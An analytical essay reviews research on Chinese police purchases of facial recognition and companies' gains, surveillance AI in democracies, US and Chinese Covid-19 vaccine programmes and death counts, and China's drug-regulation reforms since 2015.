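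Three years after the contract, companies with data-rich contracts had released about 1.9 more commercial products than companies with data-scarce ones, a gain of 20.2 per cent over their output before the contract. They had also released 2.9 more government products, a gain of 51.9 per cent, so police work did not crowd out commercial work.

Companies with data-rich contracts were older and had already made more software, so their output might have grown faster anyway. But it had not been growing faster before the contract, and the gap remained when the researchers controlled for age, size and earlier output. More companies bid for data-rich contracts, and they offered lower prices. This suggests that companies were willing to give up some revenue in return for data, though the difference in bidding may also reflect the kind of company these contracts attract.

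Most of the growth that followed a police contract happened without the extra cameras. Companies with data-scarce contracts added about 5.8 commercial products over the same three years, compared with about 7.7 for companies with data-rich contracts. Even a police force with few cameras supplies some data, so it is uncertain how much of the growth came from money and how much from data. The researchers also counted cameras rather than measuring the footage that companies received.

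### Protest and police purchases

A second study, *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), examines whether Chinese police forces buy facial recognition to control protest, whether it works, and whether companies still benefit when that is the purpose. It uses 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020, including protests, public demands and threats such as boycotts. The episodes come from GDELT, a database that extracts events from news reports around the world.

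Police in Chinese prefectures bought more facial recognition software in the quarter after local unrest. A rise in unrest of one standard deviation was followed by a rise in purchases of about 0.2 standard deviations. They also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying the software, they hired fewer officers, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks.

A simple comparison could mislead, since a fast-growing city might have both more protests and more money for software. The researchers therefore used the weather to identify protests that happened partly by chance. Bad weather can keep people at home and make it harder for police to deploy. The researchers took 18 weather measurements from 260 stations and used a statistical method called LASSO to pick the combinations that best predicted unrest. They found that the predicted part of the unrest led to purchases,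 with an effect of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

That figure is probably too high. LASSO involves random splits of the data, and when Beraja and colleagues repeated the analysis with 100 different random starting points, the median estimate was 0.24, close to the simple comparison. Weather alone predicted local unrest poorly, and the method worked only when the researchers combined local weather with whether unrest had broken out elsewhere in China on the same day. It therefore assumes that this combination affects police purchases only through local unrest.

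### Does the software prevent protest?

Prefectures that buy a lot of facial recognition tend to have a lot of unrest, so a direct comparison could make the software appear to have no effect on unrest or even to increase it. The researchers instead studied unrest when the weather favoured protest. Such weather led to less unrest where police had already bought more facial recognition. A stock of software one standard deviation larger reduced the weather's effect by about a quarter. When police had bought both software and cameras, the same increase reduced it by at least half. Cameras without the software made no clear difference, and neither did facial recognition bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies outside the security services.

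The contrast between police and other buyers is the most persuasive part, because it makes it less likely that well-run or wealthy local governments explain the result. The estimate is less solid. In its simplest form it is statistically significant only at the looser 10 per cent level, although it reaches the usual 5 per cent level once the researchers allow for local income, population and government revenue together. GDELT also counts only unrest that news outlets report. The researchers respond that Chinese censors have generally allowed reports of local unrest, and that counts from Radio Free Asia, an American-funded broadcaster, are very similar.

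They do not claim that China's political stability rests mainly on AI, or that its AI industry rests mainly on repression.

### What the companies gained

*AI-tocracy* classes a contract as politically motivated if a police or security agency signed it just after a quarter of above-median unrest in its prefecture. Two years after their first such contract, companies had released about 10 more products than they otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6 per cent. About five of these were commercial. *Autocracy and AI Innovation*, a summary of a 2021 draft by the Stanford research centre SCCEI, gives about four commercial products.

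The size of the gain depends heavily on the comparison.

| Group with the extra output | Compared with | After | Extra commercial products | Extra government products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police contract, many cameras | Police contract, few cameras | 3 years | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| Police contract after unrest | No contract | 2 years | 5.1 | 3.5 |
| Police contract after unrest predicted from weather | No contract | 2 years | 3.7 | 3.1 |
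| Police contract after unrest | Other government contract after unrest | 2 years | 5.5 | 2.2 |
| The same, allowing for company size and contract value | Other government contract after unrest | 2 years | 2.0 (not significant) | −0.1 (not significant) |

When the researchers controlled for company size and contract value, the estimated extra commercial output fell from 5.5 products to 2.0, and the lower figure was not statistically significant. A version that used the weather to predict unrest gave a similar estimate of 1.6, which was statistically significant. Beraja and colleagues object that controlling for contract value removes one way police contracts help companies. Their objection is fair if the question is whether the contracts help at all. But the lower estimates also mean that money may account for much of the benefit, which fits the growth of companies whose police customers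 had few cameras.

The new products were mostly improvements and applications, which the researchers call "micro-inventions", so they count more as building than as invention. Facial recognition companies without contracts did not lose out, but the researchers could not tell whether the industry drew engineers and investment away from other kinds of AI. Its growth may have come partly at the expense of fields less useful to the police.

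### Exports

Companies that can sell abroad are probably making good products. Companies that won their first government contract after unrest were 3.2 to 3.9 percentage points more likely to start exporting if the contract came from a police or security agency rather than another public body. Exporting was rare, with 176 deals among all 7,837 companies, and only about 1 per cent of the companies with politically motivated contracts exported between 2014 and 2021. The estimate is larger than that 1 per cent probably because it gives more weight to companies with many subsidiaries, so it describes a few large groups better than the typical contractor.

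Chinese companies held the top four places in a ranking of facial recognition accuracy by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

*Exporting Autocracy via AI*, a third study by the same four economists, looks at which countries buy AI. Beraja (2022) gives its early results in a set of lecture slides, *Data, AI, and the State*. China had AI trade links with 35 autocracies and 49 democracies, and the United States with 13 autocracies and 30 democracies, so autocracies made up 42 per cent of China's links and 30 per cent of America's. Beraja reports that autocracies and weak democracies import more Chinese AI, and that China's exports of other advanced technologies show no such pattern. China's general trade patterns are therefore unlikely to fully explain the difference.

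Still, most of China's links were with democracies. A count of links cannot show how much each buyer spent or whether it used the software against political opponents. There is better evidence that Chinese surveillance AI appeals to autocrats than that it helps create autocracies.

### False alarms and missed threats

The political scientists Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, doubt that such technology can give rulers the control they want. They accept that digital surveillance can silence people and identify opponents, at least in the short run, but they dispute the idea that AI can pick out troublemakers before they act.

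A system that predicts who is dangerous gives each person a score, and someone has to decide how high a score counts as "risky". With a high threshold, the police miss some opponents, but if they lower it to catch more, they also sweep in more harmless people, who may become angry. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this "the autocrat's calibration dilemma".

The problem is severe because serious opponents are rare, so even a system that sounds very accurate can mostly flag other people. Suppose a region has 10 million people, of whom 1,000 are organising protests, and a system catches 90 per cent of organisers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. It would flag 900 organisers and 99,990 other people, so fewer than one in a hundred names on the police's list would belong to an organiser.

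They could raise the threshold. If the system then wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of harmless people but caught only 60 per cent of organisers, the list would shrink to 10,599 names. Only about 6 per cent of them would be organisers, and the system would miss another 400. If the system still caught 900 organisers, as it did for the original list, the rate of false alarms would have to fall from 1 per cent to about 0.009 per cent for half the names to be correct.

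Better software could reduce both kinds of error. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that the dilemma would remain, because people adapt to surveillance by wearing masks, using coded language and moving to private chats. Local officials also have reasons to distort the figures, since Beijing judges them on whether they keep order. The pair call the result "threshold whiplash", in which the authorities tighten control at sensitive moments and then loosen it abruptly when the public reacts, as they did when they abandoned the zero-Covid policy in late 2022. Anastasopoulos and Lian are right that the trade-off can't disappear entirely, but it could become much less of a problem for the ruler, and they don't estimate how much less.

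Their argument is compatible with the finding that facial recognition reduces unrest. Identifying people already at a protest is easier than predicting who will organise one. People who think the cameras work may also stay at home, even if the police fail to identify the right people, and a list that is 99 per cent wrong may even spread fear more widely than an accurate one.

A government is more likely to face a backlash when false alarms affect the majority than when they affect a minority it already represses. In Xinjiang, police use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines biometric, medical, location and communications data on the Uyghur minority. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) reports that investigators found the platform chose people for detention by simple rules, despite the advanced technology used to watch them. Officials seem to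 have accepted a very large number of false alarms.

### How far the result reaches

A government can pay for any kind of software, so revenue from state contracts could help companies in many fields. State data helps only if companies can't easily get it elsewhere, officials are willing to share it, and it is useful for commercial products. Facial recognition meets all three conditions unusually well.

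Karpa and colleagues reported in 2021 that, even in China, the benefits of government data were mostly confined to surveillance technology. For self-driving cars, speech recognition and robotics, Chinese researchers often had less or worse data than their American and European counterparts. Security agencies had strong reasons to share footage with the companies that built their systems, but local governments gained nothing by sharing other data and feared getting into trouble. The health system held millions of personal files but struggled to use them.

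Karpa and colleagues also weigh the benefits of data against the drawbacks of the political system that collects it. Censorship makes connections to foreign websites slower and more expensive. In 2013 Peking University reportedly charged $1.50 a month for unlimited use of the domestic internet and $14.50 for the worldwide internet. Psychological experiments have found that people lose interest in a task when they believe someone is watching in order to control them. Karpa and colleagues infer from this that surveillance makes scientists less creative, although it may push them to produce more. They acknowledge that nobody had tested this thoroughly in Chinese universities.

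They predicted that China might take the lead in AI if large datasets remained the key to progress, and that the United States might keep it if progress depended on new ideas. Language models, which power chatbots, complicate that prediction. These models need enormous amounts of data, but mostly text and computer code, much of it from the public internet. Police video is of little use for teaching a model to write or program, and companies in democracies can collect text too. The findings on facial recognition are therefore weak evidence about who will lead in language models, though police footage could matter more for software that interprets video.

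A data subsidy does not require an authoritarian government either. Beraja and colleagues point out that developers already use health records to train diagnostic software and satellite data to improve weather forecasts. A democracy could share such data on terms set by its legislature and courts. Those institutions would also make it harder to film people's faces across a country and pass the footage to companies without the consent of those filmed.

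### Democracies use these tools too

Police forces in democracies also buy surveillance software. Sania and colleagues compared six systems in six countries, four of which they class as democracies.

| System | Country and use | Who supplied it | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety | United States: number-plate cameras | A private company | Expanding |
| Live facial recognition vans | United Kingdom: finding suspects | Private companies, or a partnership with them | Expanding |
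| SlimmeCheck | Netherlands: welfare fraud | The city of Amsterdam | Dismantled after bias audits |
| Lavender | Israel: choosing military targets in Gaza | A military intelligence unit | Reportedly no longer in use |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | China: policing in Xinjiang | The regional police, with private companies | Expanding |
| Sfera | Russia: facial recognition on the Moscow metro | Public-private partnerships | Expanding |

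The democracies' safeguards often failed in practice. Flock Safety's cameras operate in more than 6,000 American cities, and police must record a reason for each search, but many enter reasons too vague for an auditor to check. Its customers, including businesses and residents' associations, own the data collected locally. Federal agencies have used informal arrangements with local users to get round state limits on sharing it. In Britain, 13 police forces use facial recognition vans under a patchwork of recommendations, with no law specifically governing the technology. The Israeli military said analysts checked the Lavender system's targets against international law. Investigative reports said they spent about 20 seconds on each target, checking only that the person was male, although the system had an error rate of about 10 per cent.

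Sania and colleagues conclude that a country's political system does not determine whether its AI tools enable authoritarian practices. They found such practices in democracies, but their evidence can't establish that these are as common or severe there as in authoritarian states. The researchers chose six systems with enough public documentation in English. They looked for features that enable abuse and left safeguards against it for later work. The consequences also differed greatly. Moscow police used Sfera to detain at least 141 people over protests, and the platform in Xinjiang supported a programme of mass detention.

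Amsterdam was the only place where officials formally shut a system down after audits. Tests had shown that SlimmeCheck was more likely to wrongly flag applicants who were not Dutch citizens or had a non-Western nationality. The city had built the software itself and could stop using it. Flock Safety's network would be harder to close, because thousands of separate customers would have to stop using it.

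## Covid-19 vaccines: the American purchase programme and the Chinese one

In 2020 the American government helped vaccine makers by buying from them, as Chinese police had done for software companies, but on a far larger scale. China and the United States both started with the genome that Chinese scientists published on 11 January. American regulators authorised their first vaccine on 11 December. Chinese regulators approved one the same month, but it used an older technology.

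### How Operation Warp Speed worked

Developing a vaccine usually takes ten years or more, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Operation Warp Speed Contracts for COVID-19 Vaccines and Ancillary Vaccination Materials* (2021). Companies tend to finish one stage of testing before paying for the next, because the later stages cost the most and any candidate may fail. Operation Warp Speed, which the US health and defence departments announced on 15 May 2020, shifted much of that financial risk to the government so that companies could run several stages at once. Its target was 300 million doses, with the first by January 2021.

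The US government agreed to buy doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. It awarded six companies $12.8 billion between March and November 2020, according to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress (*COVID-19 Efforts to Increase Vaccine Availability and Perspectives on Initial Implementation*, 2021). The awards included orders for an initial 600 million doses. By March 2021 the programme had committed at least $20 billion.

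Officials also backed several technologies in case one failed. They chose 14 candidates from more than 100, according to *Explaining Operation Warp Speed*, a fact sheet from the Department of Health and Human Services, and eventually supported six vaccines of three types. An mRNA vaccine carries genetic instructions that make the body's cells produce the virus's "spike" protein, which the immune system then learns to recognise. A viral-vector vaccine delivers similar instructions inside a harmless virus. A protein vaccine, the only type that then had a long record of use, contains the spike protein itself.

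Companies started large-scale manufacturing during the trials. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) describes how army engineers oversaw factory construction and officials sped up visas for foreign technicians. Officials also gave priority to 18 supply contracts under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government have its orders filled before others. The companies overlapped some phases of testing but still ran the large final trials, which found both mRNA vaccines about 95 per cent effective. Production still fell behind, and by the end of January 2021 companies had released 63.7 million doses, about a third of what they owed by the end of March.

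The last part of the bargain was protection from lawsuits. Under a declaration that took effect on 4 February 2020, people generally could not sue a vaccine maker over an injury unless its wilful misconduct had caused death or serious harm. That exception is narrow. The Congressional Research Service's *The PREP Act and COVID-19, Part 1* (2022) explains that claimants must first apply to a federal compensation programme, and that they can sue in only one court, under a higher standard of proof than usual. The programme covers medical costs and lost income but not pain and suffering, and no court can review its decisions. To get vaccines sooner, the United States therefore gave up some of the accountability its courts normally provide.

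### Development money and purchase orders

GAO found that five of the six companies took federal money for development and that Pfizer only sold doses.

| Company | Type | Federal development money | Award for first 100 million doses | Government paid | US authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer, with BioNTech | mRNA | No | $1.95 billion | On delivery, after authorisation | 11 December 2020 |
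| Moderna | mRNA | Yes | $1.2 billion | At milestones | 18 December 2020 |
| Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) | Viral vector | Yes | $1 billion | At milestones | 27 February 2021 |
| AstraZeneca, with Oxford University | Viral vector | Yes | $1.2 billion | At milestones | None by March 2021 |
| Novavax | Protein | Yes | $1.6 billion | At milestones | None by March 2021 |
| Sanofi, with GSK | Protein | Yes | $1.8 billion | At milestones | None by March 2021 |

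The Congressional Research Service lists Janssen and Novavax as purchase-only too, but its own table records $456 million for the development of Janssen's vaccine. The Government Accountability Office's account is more reliable because its auditors read the contracts.

Funding vaccine development gave the government influence over manufacturers as well as speed. The five companies that took the money let officials into their factories. They also agreed that another manufacturer could make their vaccine for the government if they went bankrupt or chose to stop production. Officials could not get the same agreement from Pfizer, because they had played no part in developing its vaccine. Pfizer charged $19.50 a dose, while Moderna, which had received $430 million in April 2020 for trials and other development work, charged $12.25, plus a $3 bonus for winning authorisation by the end of January.

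Pfizer and Moderna began their final trials on the same day, 27 July 2020, and received authorisation a week apart. Pfizer was one of the world's largest drug companies and could afford to risk its own money, whereas Moderna had never brought a product to market. Federal development money was therefore probably essential to Moderna's speed but not to the arrival of the first vaccine, which was Pfizer's. But Pfizer had a guaranteed American buyer, and its German partner, BioNTech, had a grant of up to €375 million from the German government.

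### China's vaccines

State-owned Sinopharm and privately owned Sinovac made most of China's doses. Both made inactivated vaccines, which contain whole virus killed with chemicals, a method vaccine makers had used for decades. The government also backed work on newer types of vaccine, including mRNA. Much less is public about what the Chinese state paid, and on what terms, than about the American contracts.

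China started vaccinating earlier, in July 2020, when officials began offering doses to selected groups such as medical workers and border staff. This was months before the final trials had produced results, so it gave some people early protection but with a vaccine that might have proved useless or harmful. Regulators gave Sinopharm's vaccine conditional approval for general use at the end of December 2020 and Sinovac's CoronaVac in February 2021.

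China had fully vaccinated a billion people by September 2021, according to *Excess mortality in Mainland China after the end of the Zero COVID policy* (Fung, Liang and colleagues, 2026). That was about 70 per cent of its population, compared with a little over half in the United States. China did better at making and distributing a known type of product quickly.

But China's inactivated vaccines were less effective than mRNA vaccines. Before the Omicron variant appeared in late 2021, two doses of CoronaVac, one of the inactivated vaccines, reduced deaths among people aged 80 and over by an estimated 55 per cent. Inactivated vaccines worked less well against Omicron. Fosun, a Shanghai company, had held the Chinese rights to BioNTech's mRNA vaccine since March 2020, but regulators never approved it for general use on the mainland and allowed it only for resident foreigners. China authorised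 its first domestic mRNA vaccine in March 2023, after the worst wave was over.

### Where the mRNA expertise came from

Companies in two democracies made the mRNA vaccines, but they had a long head start, so their success can't simply be credited to democracy. In *US public investment in development of mRNA covid-19 vaccines*, Lalani, Nagar and colleagues (2023) traced $337 million of American public money that went into the underlying research between 1985 and 2019. Without that money there might have been no vaccines to buy, though it was only about 1 per cent of the $31.9 billion the government had spent by March 2022. They found that 92 per cent of the total went on buying doses.

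Research in several countries contributed to mRNA vaccines. Canadian government money helped researchers in British Columbia develop the fat particles that carry mRNA into cells. Katalin Karikó, who had left communist Hungary in 1985, worked with Drew Weissman at the University of Pennsylvania to make synthetic mRNA that did not trigger severe inflammation. German scientists founded the mRNA company CureVac in 2000, and the US Department of Defense later funded it.

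Japan is a useful comparison because it is a rich democracy with a large drug industry. Okuyama (2022), in *Nurturing Deep Tech to Solve Social Problems*, compared BioNTech and Moderna with a Japanese company that failed to develop an mRNA vaccine quickly, and attributed the difference largely to the years BioNTech and Moderna had spent, with government support, on the technology and on trials for other diseases. Prior expertise therefore explains better than democracy does who had an mRNA vaccine in 2020. Political openness may have helped build that expertise by letting scientists such as Karikó move and collaborate, but Japan had similar freedoms and still fell behind.

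A lack of expertise can explain why China did not invent an mRNA vaccine in 2020, but not why it refused to approve one that other countries were using.

### The two vaccines in Hong Kong

Hong Kong, a Chinese territory with its own health system, offered residents both CoronaVac and BioNTech's vaccine, so researchers could compare the two in the same city when Omicron spread in early 2022. *Effectiveness of BNT162b2 and CoronaVac vaccinations against mortality and severe complications*, a case–control study, compared the vaccination records of people who died or became severely ill with those of people who did not. For people aged 65 and over, it estimated the following reductions in the risk of death from Covid, compared with no vaccination.

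| Doses | BioNTech | CoronaVac |
|---|---|---|
| One | 73.5% | 41.6% |
| Two | 90.7% | 74.8% |
| Three | 98.0% | 95.5% |

After two doses, older people who had chosen CoronaVac still faced about a quarter of the risk that unvaccinated people did, while those who had chosen BioNTech's vaccine faced less than a tenth. A third dose almost eliminated the difference between the two vaccines.

A second Hong Kong study, *Waning effectiveness against COVID-19-related hospitalization, severe complications, and mortality*, covered adults of all ages from January to mid-August 2022. It matched each patient with up to ten other people of the same sex and similar age and health. Seven to eight months after the second dose, the two vaccines gave similar protection against death (73.8 per cent for BioNTech's and 76.6 per cent for CoronaVac). BioNTech's was better at preventing hospital admission. Three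 to four months after a third dose, it still prevented 67.1 per cent of admissions, compared with 51.3 per cent for CoronaVac.

People in Hong Kong chose their own vaccine, so the groups may have differed in ways that medical records do not show. Even so, the results suggest that mainland China's most serious failure was leaving so many old people without a third dose. According to the National Health Commission, only about 40 per cent of people over 80 had received one by late November 2022. Approving BioNTech's vaccine would have helped, especially people who stopped at two doses, but three doses of CoronaVac would have prevented most of the same deaths.

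### The end of zero-Covid

From January 2020, China tried to stop every outbreak with mass testing, quarantine and local lockdowns, a policy known as zero-Covid. The policy worked well at first. *Inferring China's excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic*, by Huang and colleagues, used internet searches about mourning and funerals to estimate that about 1.48 million fewer people than expected died between January 2020 and November 2022.

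Omicron spread too easily for the zero-Covid policy to contain it without intolerable hardship. In November 2022 people across the country protested against the lockdowns, many holding blank sheets of paper to avoid displaying slogans that the police could object to. On 7 December the government dropped most of the restrictions, a reversal that *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* treats as an example of the calibration dilemma. The virus then infected roughly nine in ten people in mainland China within weeks, at the start of winter.

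The Chinese Center for Disease Control and Prevention confirmed about 81,000 Covid deaths in hospitals between 9 December and 30 January. Researchers outside government have mostly estimated excess deaths, meaning deaths from all causes above the number normally expected. Fung and colleagues found four national estimates, including one in *Excess All-Cause Mortality in China After Ending the Zero COVID Policy* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2023).

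| Study | Evidence | People covered | Excess deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Internet searches | Everyone, December to February | 713,000 |
| Raphson and Lipsitch | Obituaries | City dwellers, December and January | 917,000 (range 425,000 to 1.45 million) |
| Jha and colleagues | A survey about deaths in the family | Everyone, December and January | 1.35 million |
| Xiao and colleagues | Obituaries and internet searches | Aged 30 and over, December and January | 1.87 million (range 0.71 to 4.43 million) |

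These figures are uncertain. Fung and colleagues rated all four studies at high risk of bias, and much of the disagreement comes from how many deaths each team expected in a normal winter. Another group applied death rates from South Korea and Hong Kong to China's population and projected only 153,000 or 249,000 Covid deaths. Even the lower figure is nearly twice the official hospital count.

The best evidence comes from two studies of official death registers in Shanghai. In one town of 66,703 people, officials registered 317 deaths in two months, compared with an expected 125. In one district, they registered 20,990 deaths in about eleven weeks, compared with an expected 7,651. Shanghai's population is older than the country's, so these rates cannot be applied directly to all of China, but they suggest that the hospital count is far too low as a measure of deaths in the whole wave.

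Zero-Covid may still have saved lives overall. Huang and colleagues' figures imply about 767,000 fewer deaths across the whole period, if search data tracked deaths accurately for three years. The United States had reported more than 545,000 Covid deaths by late March 2021. The same death rate in China would have meant over two million deaths, more than any of the four central estimates for the winter wave.

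The serious mistake was how China ended its zero-Covid policy. The government had nearly two years after approving its first vaccine to vaccinate the old. In May 2022, Cai and colleagues published a model that projected 1.55 million deaths if Omicron spread unchecked, and they recommended a gradual reopening. Officials therefore had the information they needed to avoid the mistake, unlike rulers whose fearful subordinates hide bad news from them.

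### Undisclosed contracts and uncounted deaths

American officials also kept information from the public. They used flexible contracts that are exempt from some procurement laws, and routed many of them through a firm that manages a group of contractors. GAO's *COVID-19 Contracting* (2021) found that the federal spending database showed $7.2 billion going to this firm, although nearly all of it went to five drug companies. The database is the only place where Congress and the public can follow such spending. In 2020 the campaign group Knowledge Ecology International (KEI) was still trying to obtain the vaccine purchase contracts under freedom of information law. KEI's *COVID 19 Contracts Executed by the U.S. Government* noted that outsiders did not know whether the contracts limited prices. KEI later published many of them, some with passages blacked out.

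The contracts gave the government little power over later prices. The clause that allowed another manufacturer to take over did not apply if a company sharply raised its price. Defence officials told GAO that competition made such a rise unlikely. *If Left Unchecked* (Ramachandran, 2023) reports that Moderna later announced plans to raise its price by nearly 400 per cent, although government scientists had helped develop the vaccine and taxpayers had paid for its trials. A Senate committee summoned the company's chief executive, Stéphane Bancel, to explain.

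In China the secrecy concerned the disease itself. Police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about a new illness in December 2019, and withdrew the reprimand only after he had died of Covid. The day after a Shanghai laboratory released the genome, authorities in the city closed the laboratory for "rectification". The missing death figures of 2022 and 2023 fit this pattern. The two Shanghai studies show that local officials were registering deaths, so the state had at least some of the records for which researchers tried to substitute obituaries and search data. Even those studies do not name the town or the district they cover.

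In the United States, auditors exposed the misleading database entries, and in June 2022 the government changed the system to show which companies receive the money. Bancel had to defend his price at a public hearing, though the hearing could not force him to lower it. No Chinese auditor, court or legislature has made the government publish a full count of that winter's deaths.

### The American reversal on mRNA

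The freedom to expose mistakes did not stop the United States from cutting funding for mRNA vaccines, even though the technology had worked. The cuts came under Donald Trump, whose first administration had created Operation Warp Speed. In May 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) revoked a contract worth nearly $600 million for Moderna to develop a bird flu vaccine, according to The Cancer Letter's *HHS halts nearly $500M in mRNA-related vaccine contracts*. On 5 August HHS announced that it was winding down 22 more mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. It let some late-stage contracts finish and did not cut other uses of mRNA.

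Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, said the data showed that mRNA vaccines "fail to protect effectively" against infections such as Covid and flu. Protection against infection does fade, and the virus mutates, but the vaccines' main benefit is preventing severe illness and death. In the second Hong Kong study, three doses of BioNTech's vaccine prevented about 95 per cent of deaths after three to four months. Paul Offit, a vaccine specialist at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, called the decision "just wrong" in AJMC's *RFK Jr Axes $500 Million in Funding for mRNA Vaccine Development*. The alternatives the department said it would fund included whole-virus vaccines, the broad category to which China's inactivated vaccines belong.

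The cancellations weaken the claim that democracies are better at correcting errors. An elected government can reverse a good policy as easily as a bad one, and it can ignore public criticism. The American government did publish its decision and its reasons, which specialists could check against the evidence within days. A later government can restore the funding, but a company deciding whether to invest in mRNA vaccines now has to consider that the next election could change the policy again.

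## Chinese drug development since 2015

Since 2015, China's drug regulator has made it much easier to test and sell new drugs. Before then, Chinese companies mostly copied foreign medicines. According to a Georgetown University study reported by the South China Morning Post (2026), China's share of the world's early drug development programmes rose from 8 per cent in 2015 to over 32 per cent by 2024, while the American share fell from 48 per cent to about 37.

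### What the regulator changed

In 2015 about 20,000 drug applications were waiting for review, many of them for copies of existing medicines, and the review centre at China's drug regulator had little more than a hundred reviewers. In July the regulator told the companies behind 1,622 applications to check their own trial data and threatened to punish fraud. The companies withdrew most of the applications, which suggests that much of the data would have failed an inspection. The regulator also hired hundreds of reviewers and cleared the backlog in about two years.

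The State Council, China's cabinet, ordered a wider reform that August. In the state-run Global Times article *Heavy R&D investment, strong policy support, and global cooperation drive rapid growth*, Chu (2026) credits the reform with priority reviews, faster routes for breakthrough therapies, and conditional approvals, which let a company sell a promising drug while it gathers more evidence. A company could now also hold a drug's approval without owning a factory to make it, which suited small research firms.

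In 2018 the regulator began allowing companies to start a trial 60 working days after applying, unless it objected. The average wait fell from 501 days to 87. In 2025 the regulator cut the limit to 30 working days for some innovative drugs. The United States had used a similar rule for decades, so China was adopting an American practice.

China also began to accept trial data from abroad. Before then, foreign companies usually had to repeat their trials on Chinese patients, which delayed new drugs there by years. In 2017 China joined the international council that sets common standards for drug testing, which also made Chinese data more useful to foreign regulators.

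Hospital doctors could also start trials of some experimental treatments without a licence from the drug regulator, if their hospital and its ethics committee approved. Companies often supply the treatment and use the early results to decide whether to pay for a formal trial.

### One cancer treatment in two countries

Legend Biotech, founded in Nanjing in 2014, used the hospital route for a CAR-T therapy for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. In CAR-T therapy, doctors remove some of a patient's immune cells, technicians add a gene that makes the cells attack the cancer, and doctors return the cells to the patient.

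Doctors in Xi'an treated their first patient in March 2016. In June 2017 the company reported at a conference in Chicago that 33 of the first 35 patients had gone into remission. That December Janssen, part of the American company Johnson & Johnson, paid $350 million upfront for a share of the rights. The first patient in the American trial joined in July 2018, more than two years after the first in China.

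Scientists at the US National Cancer Institute began testing a CAR-T therapy against the same target in 2014, before Legend tested its own, so American rules did not prevent an early start. American patients also got Legend's finished product before Chinese patients did, since American regulators approved it in February 2022 and Chinese regulators in August 2024.

A company starting today would face these steps.

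| Step | China | United States | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a candidate drug | About half the American time, by some industry estimates | Usually several years | Lower in China, mainly because of wages |
| Test its safety in animals | Several months | Several months | Lower in China, where contract laboratories charge less |
| Get permission for a company trial | 60 working days, or 30 for some new drugs | 30 calendar days | Small in both |
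| Get permission for a hospital doctor's trial | Approval by the hospital and its ethics committee | 30 calendar days, as for a company | Lower in China, where early batches need not meet every commercial standard |
| Recruit the first patients | Often faster, because large hospitals see so many patients | Often slower, because many trials compete for patients | Lower in China per patient |

Companies rarely publish what each step costs. Estimates of how much they save by running an early trial in China range from about a third to well over half.

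The official waiting time to start a clinical trial is shorter in the United States than in China. China's advantage comes from cheaper laboratory work, faster patient recruitment and trials that doctors start through their hospitals. An American doctor who wants to test an unapproved drug normally needs the same clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as a company does.

### Many trials, fewer new kinds of drug

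Companies and institutions registered a record 5,215 drug trials in China in 2025, more than double the number in 2020, according to *China's biotech boom* (Zhang, 2026). Only about 3,000 of them (57.5 per cent) were for new drugs. The rest tested whether a generic drug works in the body the same way as the original.

Many successful Chinese drugs fall between "first-in-class" drugs, which are the first to treat a disease by acting on the body in a particular way, and "me-too" drugs, which act in the same way as an existing drug, with small changes. Ivonescimab, a cancer drug from the Chinese company Akeso, was a real advance that used known biology. It blocks two proteins that separate drugs already blocked. In a Chinese lung cancer trial reported in 2024, it held back the disease for a median of 11.1 months, compared with 5.8 months for Keytruda, one of the world's best-selling medicines.

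Other counts suggest that China has moved well beyond copying. Xinhua's *China aims to cement its place at forefront of biomedical innovation* (2026) reports that China had 4,751 innovative drugs in development at the end of 2025, a third of the world total. Regulators approved 38 innovative drugs in China in the first half of 2026, 31 of them developed by Chinese companies. *Trump can strengthen US biotech by getting restrictions right* (Gerrish, 2026) puts the Chinese share of new molecules entering human trials at nearly half in the first half of 2025, up from 17 per cent a decade earlier. None of these figures shows what share of the drugs are first in class.

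On 18 September 2026, ten Chinese government agencies published a plan under which China should produce at least 25 per cent of the world's first-in-class drugs by 2030. The agencies also want the innovative drug sector to grow by at least 20 per cent a year, and at least five Chinese drugs to reach annual global sales of more than $1 billion each. Global Times' *China unveils a new five-year plan for developing pharmaceutical industry* (2026) gives a revenue target for the larger companies of 3.5 trillion yuan, or $522 billion. The 25 per cent goal will be harder to meet than the revenue target, because officials can steer companies towards higher revenue more easily than towards scientific discoveries.

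### What the licensing totals measure

In a typical licensing deal, a Chinese company sells a foreign one the right to develop or market its drug outside China. State media reported 81 such deals worth $110 billion in the first half of 2026. *Record Chinese biotech out-licensing meets rising US scrutiny* (Li, 2026) gives the same total but takes it from the state broadcaster CCTV, so it does not independently confirm the figure.

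Arnold & Porter, an American law firm, provides better support in *National Security Controls and the Life Sciences Sector* (2026), which puts deals in 2025 at $137 billion, up from $13.9 billion in 2021. Chu writes that the first half of 2026 reached 80 per cent of the 2025 total, and 80 per cent of $137 billion is indeed about $110 billion. But Pharmaceutical Executive's *What Steps US Regulators Are Taking to Promote Domestic Investment* (2026) gives only $43 billion for the first five months of 2026. One extra month is unlikely to explain the difference, and the trade magazine may have counted fewer kinds of deal.

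State media totals also need checking. Chu reports that deals between 2015 and 2024 totaled more than $1.2 trillion, which can't be right if the 2021 total was $13.9 billion and the 2025 total of $137 billion was a record.

Even accurate deal totals exaggerate the money that changes hands, because they include payments due only if a drug passes later trials or sells well, and most experimental drugs fail. The upfront payment is usually a small part of the announced value. The totals are still good evidence that foreign companies want Chinese drugs, because their experts examine the data before they pay.

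### Why the industry grew

State planning does not explain why Chinese drug development grew when it did. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which the US Congress created in 2022, says that China has made biotechnology a priority for 20 years. For roughly the first half of that period, China produced few new drugs of its own.

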